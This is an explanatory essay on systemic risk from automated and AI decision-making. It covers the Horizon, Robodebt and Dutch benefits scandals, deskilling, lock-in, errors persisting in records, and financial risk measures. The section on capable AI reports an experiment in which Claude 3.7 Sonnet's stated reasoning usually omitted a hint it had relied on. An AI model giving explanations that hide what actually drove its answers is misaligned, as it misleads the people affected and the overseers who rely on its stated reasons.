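People's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% used them regularly. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without checking it, and 56% had made mistakes because of AI. Someone can distrust AI in general and still accept a particular answer because checking takes too long. Low stated trust therefore doesn't prevent over-reliance or predict that large numbers of people will stop using AI. The survey did not follow the same people before and after a failure.

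### When lost trust is a useful correction

If people trusted a system too much, losing some of that trust makes them safer. Whether a scare helps depends on what they do instead. Suppose an AI system misses 2% of fractures, a doctor working alone misses 4%, and a doctor who checks the system's work misses 1%. Among 10,000 patients with fractures, the number missed is:

| Doctors' response | Fractures missed |
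|---|---|
| Accept the AI's reading without checking | 200 |
| Check the AI's reading | 100 |
| Stop using the AI | 400 |

After a report that the system makes mistakes, doctors miss 100 fewer fractures if they start checking its results, but 200 more if they stop using it. In this example, too little trust is worse than too much. The opposite would be true if the system missed more fractures than the doctors did on their own.

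California's response to Cruise looks like a useful correction, because it removed one company for specific reasons and left passengers with an alternative. Germany's nuclear closures look more like an overreaction, if the estimate by Jarvis and colleagues is right. They conclude that the phase-out's benefits exceed its costs only if one greatly overstates the danger of an accident. Many Germans would reply that they also objected to nuclear waste, and had since long before Fukushima.

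AI providers can help limit the loss of trust to the tasks and versions a flaw affects by publishing which ones they are. A hospital that knows its system misses one kind of tumour can have radiologists read the scans for that tumour and keep using the system for other scans.

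## Wrong automated decisions and the years spent correcting them

When a computer wrongly records that someone owes money, the harm continues until somebody reverses the decision, which can take decades longer than fixing the software. The best evidence comes from three scandals: the British Post Office's Horizon software, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare-benefits affair. None of them involved a highly capable AI system. Horizon was accounting software, Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and the Dutch tax authority used a basic risk-scoring model, while its officials made the harshest decisions themselves. These cases are good evidence of how institutions handle automated errors, but not of how often AI makes them.

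### Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Independent postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office required them to cover losses. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs sometimes made a branch's accounts show losses that had never happened, and that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that this could happen. Every branch used the same system, so similar false losses appeared across the country.

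Postmasters complained almost from the start, but the Post Office insisted that the data was reliable and told many callers that nobody else had the problem. Suppose one postmaster in 1,000 steals each year, while the software wrongly shows a loss at one branch in 200. Five out of six recorded losses are then false, but an institution certain of its software will treat all six as theft.

The inquiry estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. The Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters, and many of them lost their businesses or went bankrupt. Families attribute 13 suicides to the false losses. The inquiry could not establish the connection but considers it a real possibility.

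In December 2019 the High Court ruled for 555 claimants. The judge compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the Earth is flat", according to Computer Weekly. The Post Office settled for £58 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants only about £20,000 each. Parliament did not quash most of the convictions until 2024. In July 2026 the inquiry's chair wrote that its five remaining volumes were months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). At the end of November the police were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

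### Robodebt

Robodebt searched for overpaid social security benefits as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Peter Whiteford, an expert who advised the public inquiry into the scheme, explained in The Conversation that this method assumed stable earnings, which many benefit recipients do not have.

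Suppose someone is unemployed for half the year and receives A$550 a fortnight, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Averaging the year's earnings gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the program calculates that the person should have received only A$100 a fortnight while unemployed. It then issues a debt of A$5,850, or A$450 for each of those 13 fortnights, although the person owes nothing.

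Officials had previously checked such mismatches themselves and opened about 20,000 reviews a year. Automation raised the number to about 20,000 a week. An Australian Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

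Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but their decisions were unpublished and set no binding precedent. The government could lose one case, cancel that debt and continue with the rest. The inquiry also criticised the offices of the ombudsman and the information commissioner, which were supposed to provide independent oversight (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023)). According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. It reduced existing debts of this kind to zero in 2020.

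### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. A model scored claims for risk, and for some years it counted not having Dutch nationality as a warning sign. The score only selected claims for officials to check. The officials then applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove payment of a €500 contribution might have to repay all of it. They also treated all the customers of a suspect childcare agency as likely fraudsters, so suspicion of one business could stop payments to hundreds of families.

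The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, which made other warnings easy to dismiss. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. That same year Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo urging it to compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it. A parliamentary inquiry described an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

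Palmen later became the state secretary in charge of the recovery. Her progress report, Palmen (2026), covers separate schemes for victims' children, former partners and bereaved relatives. Authorities placed more than 2,000 victims' children outside their homes, but when Statistics Netherlands compared the victims' families with similar families, it did not find that the affair had made such measures more common. Some of those children would probably have been taken into care anyway.

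### What redress has cost

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main period of errors** | 2000–2017 | 2015–2019 | About 2005–2019 |
| **People harmed** | More than 13,300 compensated, about 1,000 convicted | About 433,000 billed | About 42,000 recognised parents |
| **Turning point** | Court ruling, December 2019 | Government halt, November 2019 | Court reversal, October 2019 |
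| **Redress so far** | More than £1.7 billion paid | A$112 million paid in 2022 and A$548.5 million approved in 2026, besides refunds | More than €1.7 billion paid, plus about €1 billion in debt relief |
| **Average compensation** | About £125,000 | About A$3,800 per registered claimant in 2026 | About €40,400 |

The Horizon total is from October 2026, when 87% of claims had been settled and the government gave victims until the following summer to apply (Lloyd, 2026, *Post Office scandal*). Earlier that year, a minister, Baroness Lloyd, estimated that the final bill for victims would be £2.3 billion (Lloyd, 2026, *Horizon IT system*). That estimate excludes other large costs. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office has spent more than £250 million on lawyers, and that the inquiry and the police investigation have cost about £50 million each.

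A reasonable estimate of what Robodebt cost the government is about A$750 million in refunds plus A$660 million in compensation and costs. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost above A$2.4 billion, but that figure seems to include all A$1.73 billion of the false debts. People paid less than half of that amount, and cancelling the rest cost the government nothing because nobody owed it. According to Information Age, the 2026 settlement includes up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for lawyers.

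The Dutch compensation figures come mainly from the government's answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament, and run to the end of 2025. Dividing the total by the average payment gives the approximate number of recognised victims. The debt relief figure comes from a parliamentary document from the publisher 1848. About 69,500 parents had applied for compensation (Officiële Bekendmakingen), so the authorities also had to examine many claims they rejected. The government aims to complete financial compensation for parents by the end of 2027 (Staten-Generaal).

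Redress can cost far more than the original sums because it also has to cover what people lost through paying them. Suppose a postmaster repaid a false £10,000 loss in 2006, lost the branch and went four years without work that had paid £25,000 a year. With 3% annual interest for 20 years, the refund comes to about £18,000. Lost earnings add £100,000, and compensation for distress might add £20,000. The total is about £138,000, almost 14 times the original sum, excluding fees for lawyers and claims assessors.

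The same arithmetic can turn a profitable debt-collection programme into a loss. If it collects an average of D from each person, a fraction e of them owed nothing, and each wrongly billed person costs C in compensation and administration on top of the refund, the programme breaks even when

e = D/(C + D)

If each correct bill brings in €1,000 and each wrong one costs €10,000, the programme loses money once more than 9% of its bills are wrong. If each wrong bill costs €75,000, that threshold falls to 1.3%.

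Governments sometimes knowingly pay some people more than they lost, because measuring each loss is slow. By July 2026, about 9,300 people in the largest Horizon scheme had received fixed sums totalling £704 million, an average of nearly £76,000 (*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026)). Some victims had been held liable for only tens or hundreds of pounds. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported that fixed-sum claims in a smaller Horizon scheme took an average of 24 working days to conclude once the paperwork was complete, compared with 147 for individual assessments. Individual assessment also has higher legal costs. By the end of June 2026, the government and the Post Office had spent £126 million on legal costs just to run the Horizon schemes (*Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026)).

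Officials also underestimated how many people they had harmed. The largest Horizon scheme opened for six months in 2020 and was expected to receive a few hundred claims (National Audit Office (2026)). By the deadline 2,417 people had applied, and the Post Office paused processing because it could not afford to pay them all, according to Asian Trader. The scheme had received 14,609 claims by July 2026.

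Other victims never apply for compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave Robodebt victims until 6 March 2026 to register for it. About 125,000 did, or 29% of the people billed. Some of the others may not have qualified, but people whom a government has falsely accused also have good reason to ignore its letters.

### Why the errors lasted so long

In all three cases, the person affected had to prove the system wrong. Australians had to find payslips from several years earlier, and Dutch parents had to account for every childcare payment. English courts presume that a computer works properly unless someone produces evidence otherwise. Until 1999, prosecutors had to show that a computer was reliable before using its records, but Parliament repealed the requirement because it had become cumbersome (Marshall, 2020). The repeal took effect just as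 Horizon was being introduced in branches.

Postmasters could not easily get the evidence they needed. According to the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, they could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. Only the Post Office could ask Fujitsu for the full record of what staff had typed. Fujitsu employees could change a branch's accounts without the postmaster's knowledge, and the court thought this probably happened about once a day over the life of the system. There were no logs of such access before 2009, and until 2015 the logs showed only when employees signed in and out. Horizon also had no way to record that a postmaster disputed a figure, so a contested debt looked the same as an accepted one.

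Each false debt then became the basis for other decisions. A court might convict a postmaster because of a loss recorded by Horizon, then order them to repay it or go to prison. A postmaster who could not pay might go bankrupt. This is a cascade in the sense used earlier, except that people and institutions pass on the error. Reversing the original decision does not reverse the later ones. A court can quash a conviction, but by then the branch has a new owner and the postmaster's marriage may have ended.

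Institutions also have a strong financial reason to defend the system. Suppose that if an agency settled one complaint for £5,000, it would reveal 10,000 similar cases that would cost £75,000 each. The agency would then face £750 million in claims, so its managers may think it sensible to spend £1 million on lawyers instead. Delay increases the final bill, but those managers have often left before it arrives, and taxpayers pay most of it.

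### What capable AI changes

Older systems could automate only decisions that fitted a formula or a score. Language models can read doctors' letters and tenancy agreements, so agencies can use them for judgments that once needed a caseworker. If many agencies use the same model, they may all reject the same person, as employers that share a hiring model can.

A language model can write a convincing reason for a wrong decision. A disabled person who is refused without explanation may suspect a mistake, but a letter that cites the medical report and explains why the criteria are not met is harder to question. The explanation may also leave out what determined the result. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average.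 Newer models may disclose more of what influenced their answers, but an agency cannot assume that a stated reason is the real one.

Anyone with a calculator could reproduce a Robodebt error, but an AI decision may be impossible to reproduce, because the developer can update or retire the model and the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model refuses a particular application 30% of the time. Reviewers who rerun the application a year later will probably see it approved, but they will not know whether the first refusal came from chance, an older version of the model or a document now missing from the file.

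Capable AI could also make errors much easier to find. Rechecking 433,000 files at half an hour each would take about 130 full-time workers one year. An AI system could do a first reading within days and group the cases that seem to share a fault. It could also help people write appeals, or detect that hundreds of postmasters were describing the same problem. But a checker built on the same model as the original system may repeat its mistakes, and the institution has to be willing to learn about its errors. The Post Office at first denied in court that Fujitsu's log of known errors existed.

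### Recent cases

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Journalists who reconstructed the project in June 2025 found that the city had removed sensitive information, tested the model for bias and consulted experts. The first version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. The developers corrected this, but in a live trial in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it found problems no more accurately than caseworkers. The city abandoned the system. This was also a simple model, but the case shows that a trial can lead a city to stop a bad system before thousands of its decisions have to be undone.

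The consulting firm Deloitte used a language model to help prepare a 2025 report for the Australian government on an automated system that penalises jobseekers. The report cited nonexistent academic works and included an invented quotation from a court ruling on Robodebt. After a university researcher noticed the errors, Deloitte corrected the report and refunded part of its fee. The errors did not directly affect anyone's payments, but the system under review had caused harm without AI. In 2025, the ombudsman found that it had cancelled 964 people's payments after a new law required officials to consider each person's circumstances first.

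Courts have also issued decisions that contain errors apparently made by AI. In June 2025 an appeals court in Georgia threw out a divorce-related order because the judge had relied on two cases that do not exist. The appeals court suspected that AI had invented the cases, and it fined the husband's lawyer, who had prepared the order, $2,500. That October US federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate told a senator that members of their staff had used AI to draft rulings that contained serious errors. Both judges withdrew the rulings after lawyers pointed out problems. The lawyers did so within days in Wingate's case and after about three weeks in Neals's, but people who apply for benefits seldom have a lawyer to check the decision.

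Families have sued the health insurer UnitedHealth over a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long elderly patients will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families continue to argue that the company had broken its contracts.

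The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal a refusal, and that 90% of the refusals they appeal are overturned. If so, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The 90% figure does not measure the overall error rate, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if even 10% of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, 9,980 patients would have lost care they were entitled to, about 55 times as many as won on appeal.

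## Lost skills, lock-in and incomplete recovery

Compensation can repay people for a failure, but it can't restore skills that nobody has practised for years. A small, lasting loss can also cost more than a large, brief one. If a country loses 5% of its output for one quarter and then recovers fully, the cost is 1.25% of a year's output. If it loses 1% permanently, and future losses are discounted at 3% a year, the cost is 0.01/0.03, or about 33% of a year's output.

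Even if the 1% loss fades, halving every ten years, it still adds up to about 10% of a year's output, eight times the cost of the bad quarter.

### What financial crises leave behind

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that after financial crises, growth returned to normal but did not speed up enough to make up the lost output. In the traditional view, output grows unusually fast after a recession until it catches up with its earlier trend. Using data from 190 countries, they estimated how growth depends on growth in the preceding years and on whether a crisis has happened, then traced the effect of a crisis forward. Output stayed about 5% below its old path after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, 10% after a banking crisis and 15% when both happened together. Output partly rebounded after civil wars. Cerra and Saxena (2018),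 in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, extended the claim to all types of recession.

Economists disagree about whether such losses are permanent or just slow to fade. A model that looks back only a few years can miss a return to trend that takes decades, a problem John Cochrane raised in 1988. Some studies of the United States found a strong rebound after recessions, but Cerra, Fatás and Saxena report in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* that the rebound was very small in other countries. They also cite Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's study of 100 banking crises, in which income took about eight years on average to regain its earlier level. If trend growth is 2% a year, a country that regains its earlier income after eight years is still about 15% below trend.

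It is also hard to prove that the crisis caused the loss. In *Long-Term Damage from the Great Recession in OECD Countries*, Ball compared later estimates of what economies could produce with the path forecasters expected in 2007. The average shortfall was 8.4%, with almost none in Australia and Switzerland and more than 30% in Greece, Hungary and Ireland. This method exaggerates the damage if the 2007 forecasts were too optimistic, and Cerra and Saxena found strong evidence of such optimism before financial crises. John Fernald and others argue that American productivity growth had slowed before the crisis began. Cerra and colleagues reply that a productivity slowdown cannot explain what happened in many other countries.

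The cause of the loss affects how far these results apply to AI. Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Hysteresis Effects*, found that lasting falls in demand reduce employment and investment but leave output per worker largely unchanged. People stay unemployed for a long time or stop looking for work. An AI failure would probably do similar lasting damage only if it put many people out of work or caused a financial crisis. Cecchetti and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which a fault in an AI system that runs a power grid or telecom network paralyses payments and trading. No AI failure has done so yet. The 10% estimate for banking crises is a poor guide to the effects of an outage that lasts a few days.

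### Do doctors get worse when AI helps them?

AI can also cause lasting losses that have no close parallel in finance, such as people losing the ability to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the tool's introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31%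 lower than before.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of AI use and found no significant loss of skill. The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so their levels can't be compared with the Polish ones.

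| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, experienced doctors** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| **Norway, experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Norway, inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had before they started using it, although this could be due to chance. In a review of 44 randomised trials cited by Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. Either the Polish doctors became so much less careful that they cancelled out the tool's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation is plausible because, after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and examinations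 rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each patient, but Zhou notes that the study did not report how long they spent looking.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the tool is gone. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect reduced motivation and focus. However, the Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a drop of about five percentage points. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year Japanese study, found no decline in unaided detection, but improvement with practice over that time could have hidden some loss.

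### Losing a skill and never learning it

The damage may be greater for people who start their careers with AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors, the skill engineers would need if the AI failed. However, a quiz straight after one task is weak evidence of what people learn over several years.

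If 4% of a profession retires each year and the replacements never learn to work without AI, a third of the workforce will be unable to do so after ten years, and more than half after twenty. The change would be hard to notice while the AI works. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) simulated an organisation whose average skill score fell from 0.59 to 0.49 in five years, but assumed the decay instead of measuring it. Varying the speed of decay changed the worst losses by only about 3%, while varying how strongly errors were correlated across decisions changed them by 14%.

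In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest situations while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the plane by hand mostly well, even though many rarely practised it, but they had more trouble keeping track of its position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Physical skills may therefore last better than mental skills such as thinking ahead, which are closer to what AI replaces in offices and hospitals.

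In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the crew to fly the plane by hand. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recovered control. All 228 people on board died. Yet flying became far safer as automation spread. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that the risk of death per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, training and air traffic control account for some of this improvement, but the record does not support the idea that lost skills usually outweigh the benefits of automation.

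### Why it is hard to go back

Organisations often keep an old method for a while after they adopt AI, then stop paying for it. Staff take other jobs, nobody updates the paper forms, and the supplier of the older software ends its support. Each step saves money while the AI works. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had for more than a decade used an automated system that did not use AI. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

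Lock-in occurs when the cost of switching back to an earlier method keeps an organisation using one it would no longer choose. Suppose an insurer has replaced its claims handlers with AI, rebuilding the team would cost €10 million, and borrowing costs 10% a year. The insurer will return to human handlers only if they are cheaper than the AI by more than €1 million a year, the interest on the rebuilding cost. If the AI becomes €800,000 a year more expensive than people, the insurer will keep using it, though it would have switched to people if it had kept its team. The AI provider could also charge the insurer almost €1 million a year more than human handlers would cost without losing its business.

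Money alone may not rebuild a team quickly. Suppose a country needs 100 specialists, training takes five years, and each specialist can train two people at a time. If 34 specialists remain, they can train 68 more and restore the full number in five years. If only 10 remain, there will be 30 after five years and 90 after ten years, so recovery takes more than a decade.

The United States had to rebuild lost expertise to make Fogbank, a classified material used in some nuclear warheads. When officials needed more of it in the 2000s, they had few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had left. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the problems had cost $69 million and helped delay refurbishing the warheads by about a year. The new material at first differed from the old because modern cleaning removed an impurity that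 the original process had relied on without anyone realising.

Working fallbacks greatly reduce the harm from a failure. When ransomware shut down the computers of Ireland's health service in May 2021, hospitals switched to paper for much of their work. Restoring the systems took about four months, but most care continued in some form. Paper would not help the hospitals in the earlier example, which had kept too few radiologists to read scans without AI.

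### Wrong outputs that stay in the records

Correcting a model doesn't correct the text it has already produced. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and found invented phrases or whole sentences in its transcripts of about 1% of the recordings. The Associated Press reported the same year that a medical transcription tool based on Whisper deleted the original audio. A doctor who later doubts one of that tool's transcripts has no recording to check it against.

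Copying then spreads the error. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues reported in 2022 that about half of the text in the medical notes of one large American health system duplicated earlier notes about the same patient. An allergy recorded by mistake could therefore appear in ten notes by different doctors and look like ten confirmations. If 1% of a million records are wrong and nobody knows which, checking them all at ten minutes each would take 100 full-time workers about a year.

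An error can also enter the data that developers use to train new models. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that seems to have arisen when software scanned a 1950s paper and joined words from two neighbouring columns. It later appeared in about 20 scientific papers, perhaps helped by a translation mistake. In 2025, researchers found that several language models reproduced it. Removing it from future models is difficult because training datasets are enormous and often secret.

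In an extreme version of this problem, called model collapse, models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues produced it in 2024 by training each generation of a model mainly on text from the one before. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the outcome depends on whether the original data is kept. In their simple statistical model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting level if each generation's data is added to all the earlier data.

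The second case is closer to what developers do, since they keep older text and filter what they add. Language models have also continued to improve while AI-written text has spread online. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that by late 2024, AI had written or heavily edited about 24% of the text in corporate press releases and 18% in consumer complaints about financial services. These figures don't measure how much of that text is wrong, and there is no good estimate of how many false AI outputs databases contain. The danger is probably greatest for facts with few independent sources, such as one patient's medical history, because there are few correct copies to outweigh an error.

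### When failures arrive before recovery is complete

Suppose failures arrive at rate a, and each removes a share s of an organisation's original capacity. If L is the share currently missing, recovery restores rL a year. Losses settle at the level where the damage added each year, as, equals the recovery. The average loss is therefore

L = as/r

If two failures a year each remove 3% of full capacity, and recovery has a half-life of one year, the recovery rate r is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year. The average loss is then 0.06/0.69, or about 8.7%. Someone who looked at each failure separately would see only a 3% loss that soon began to shrink. If each failure instead removes 3% of the remaining capacity, the average loss is slightly lower, at 8.0%.

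Faster recovery helps as much as rarer failures. Cutting the half-life from one year to one month would lower the average loss from 8.7% to 0.7%, the same as cutting the failure rate from two a year to one every six years. If nothing recovers, r is zero and losses keep accumulating. Cerra and Saxena describe a real case, arguing that poor countries fall further behind rich ones because they have deeper and more frequent recessions, each of which permanently lowers output. If each recession permanently lowered output by 3%, ten would leave it 26% lower than it would otherwise have been.

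### Could small losses add up to a catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it as a single decisive event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that AI could also cause one gradually, as smaller ethical and social harms accumulate past a critical threshold. Some of these harms, such as surveillance, can come from AI that works as its owners intend, so the argument covers more than failures.

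The formula above doesn't produce such a threshold, because losses settle at a stable level. A small change does. Suppose that repairs depend on the capacity that is left, since it supplies the engineers and the money. Recovery is then rL(1 − L) a year, which can never exceed r/4. With the same half-life and 3% lost in each failure, the results are:

| Failures a year | Level at which the loss settles |
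|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 6 | None, so capacity keeps falling |

In this model, going from five failures a year to six causes a collapse, even though the sixth failure is no worse than the others. The model shows that Kasirzadeh's argument is coherent, but the threshold comes from an assumption about recovery, and nobody has measured whether real societies behave this way.

Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War typically regained their former relative size within about 15 years. Help from undamaged places can keep a city recovering even when it has little capacity left, but no such help would be available if every place failed at once.

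Lasting losses are also much less severe than an existential catastrophe. People in a country whose output stays 10% below its old trend may still be richer than their grandparents within a few decades. Losses would destroy humanity's potential only if they undermined the ability to recover at all, for example by leaving nobody who can run essential systems without AI. Cecchetti and colleagues treat complete reliance on AI as a possible future development. Kasirzadeh's argument states no threshold, which makes it hard to refute, like Perrow's theory of accidents. But someone who waits for one decisive event could miss a decline that is already under way, and that part of the argument doesn't depend on where the threshold lies.

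### Shocks that leave a system stronger

Some disruptions leave people better off. During a two-day strike on the London Underground in February 2014, many commuters had to find new routes. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems found from travel-card data that about 5% of those affected kept their new route afterwards, presumably because it was better. An AI outage might similarly reveal that a hospital's slower method catches errors the AI misses. In some economic models, recessions also raise later growth by closing weak firms, though the lasting losses described above suggest that this benefit is usually too small to offset the damage.

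Aviation has one of the best records of learning from disasters. After two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people, airlines and regulators standardised the phrases that pilots and controllers use, and airlines began training junior crew to challenge their captains. After the crash of Air France flight 447, regulators required more training in recovering from a stall, the loss of lift that brought down the plane.

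Learning of this kind changes the repeated-failure formula, because the failure rate a falls over time. If the lessons from each failure cut the rate of later failures by 10%, the rate drops from two a year to 0.7 after ten failures, and the average loss eventually falls from 8.7% to about 3%. AI may offer fewer chances to learn this way, because developers replace models within months and a fix for one model may not work on the next. An airliner design, by contrast, stays in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash can protect passengers on millions of later flights.

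## Measuring systemic risk from AI

Bank regulators try to measure how much each institution adds to systemic risk so that they can demand more capital from the most dangerous ones. To do this, they need long records of share prices, debts and losses. Some of these records exist for AI companies, but they mostly describe what happens to the companies' investors, not to the people who depend on the companies' systems.

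### CoVaR

Value at risk is the loss that a bank or market exceeds on only a small share of days, for example 5%. In *CoVaR* (2016), the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier calculated the value at risk of the whole financial system given the state of one institution. The institution's contribution is

ΔCoVaR = system's value at risk when the institution is in distress − system's value at risk when it is in its normal state

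Suppose many companies in a sector rely on one AI provider. The sector loses more than $2 billion on 5% of the days when the provider is running normally, and more than $9 billion on 5% of the days when it is down. The provider's ΔCoVaR is the difference, $7 billion. This is not the average cost of an outage, because both figures are thresholds for the worst 5% of days in their group.

Adrian and Brunnermeier acknowledge that ΔCoVaR measures association, not causation. A small software company that runs on the same provider and is down on the same days would also score $7 billion, even though few people would notice if it failed alone.

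Calculating ΔCoVaR for an AI provider would require data on the sector's losses on many days when the provider was down. If the provider is down on five days a year, four years of records contain 20 such days, and only one of them falls in the worst 5%. By then the provider will have replaced its models several times. For banks, researchers estimate losses from share prices, but these can miss what an outage costs customers. Amazon's share price, for example, rose 1.6% on the day of its October 2025 cloud outage. Insurers and outage-tracking companies hold some loss data, but nobody publishes a daily record for a whole sector.

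### SRISK

Expected-shortfall measures reverse the direction and estimate how much an institution would lose in a market crisis. The best known is SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle described in 2017. It estimates how much capital a firm would lack:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − m)E

Here D is the firm's debt, E is the market value of its shares, and m is the fraction of that value the shares would probably lose in a severe market fall, often defined as a 40% drop over six months. k is the share of its assets that the firm should fund with its own capital, usually 8%. A bank with $900 billion of debt, whose shares are worth $100 billion and would lose half their value in such a fall, has an SRISK of $72 billion − $46 billion = $26 billion.

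Suppose an AI company has $50 billion of debt and shares worth $1 trillion, which would lose 70% of their value in a severe market decline. Its SRISK is $4 billion − $276 billion = −$272 billion, so it has far more capital than it needs. Its debts would have to exceed $3.45 trillion before SRISK turned positive. SRISK can be calculated for any listed AI company, but the result would be the same whether its customers were hospitals or people looking for recipes. SRISK is more useful for assessing banks that have lent to AI companies.

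### DebtRank

Network measures trace losses from one institution to the next. Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced one such measure, DebtRank, in 2012. In DebtRank, each link has a strength between 0 and 1, and each institution passes on its distress only once, so losses do not circulate forever.

Suppose a cloud host fails. A payments company depends on it for 50% of its work, and a supermarket chain depends on it for 10%. The supermarket also depends on the payments company for 40% of its sales.

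1. The payments company loses 50% of its capacity and the supermarket loses 10%.
2. The payments company's trouble costs the supermarket another 0.4 × 50% = 20%, for a total of 30%.
3. If the payments company accounts for 20% of the sector's economic value and the supermarket for 30%, the host's DebtRank is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.19, or 19% of the sector.

This approach comes closer to what matters for AI, but it requires data on who depends on whom, and how heavily. Central banks have such data for loans between banks, but Cecchetti and colleagues point out that it is of little use for assessing the failure of a model that many banks share. Since January 2025, EU financial firms have had to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. However, a contract does not show how much work would stop without the supplier, and few other sectors have a comparable register.

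### Concentration indices

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares, and ranges from almost 0 to 10,000. Under US competition authorities' 2023 guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Based on the market shares Menlo Ventures estimated for language models in late 2025, the three largest providers alone contribute 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770. The three largest cloud providers contribute about 1,410.

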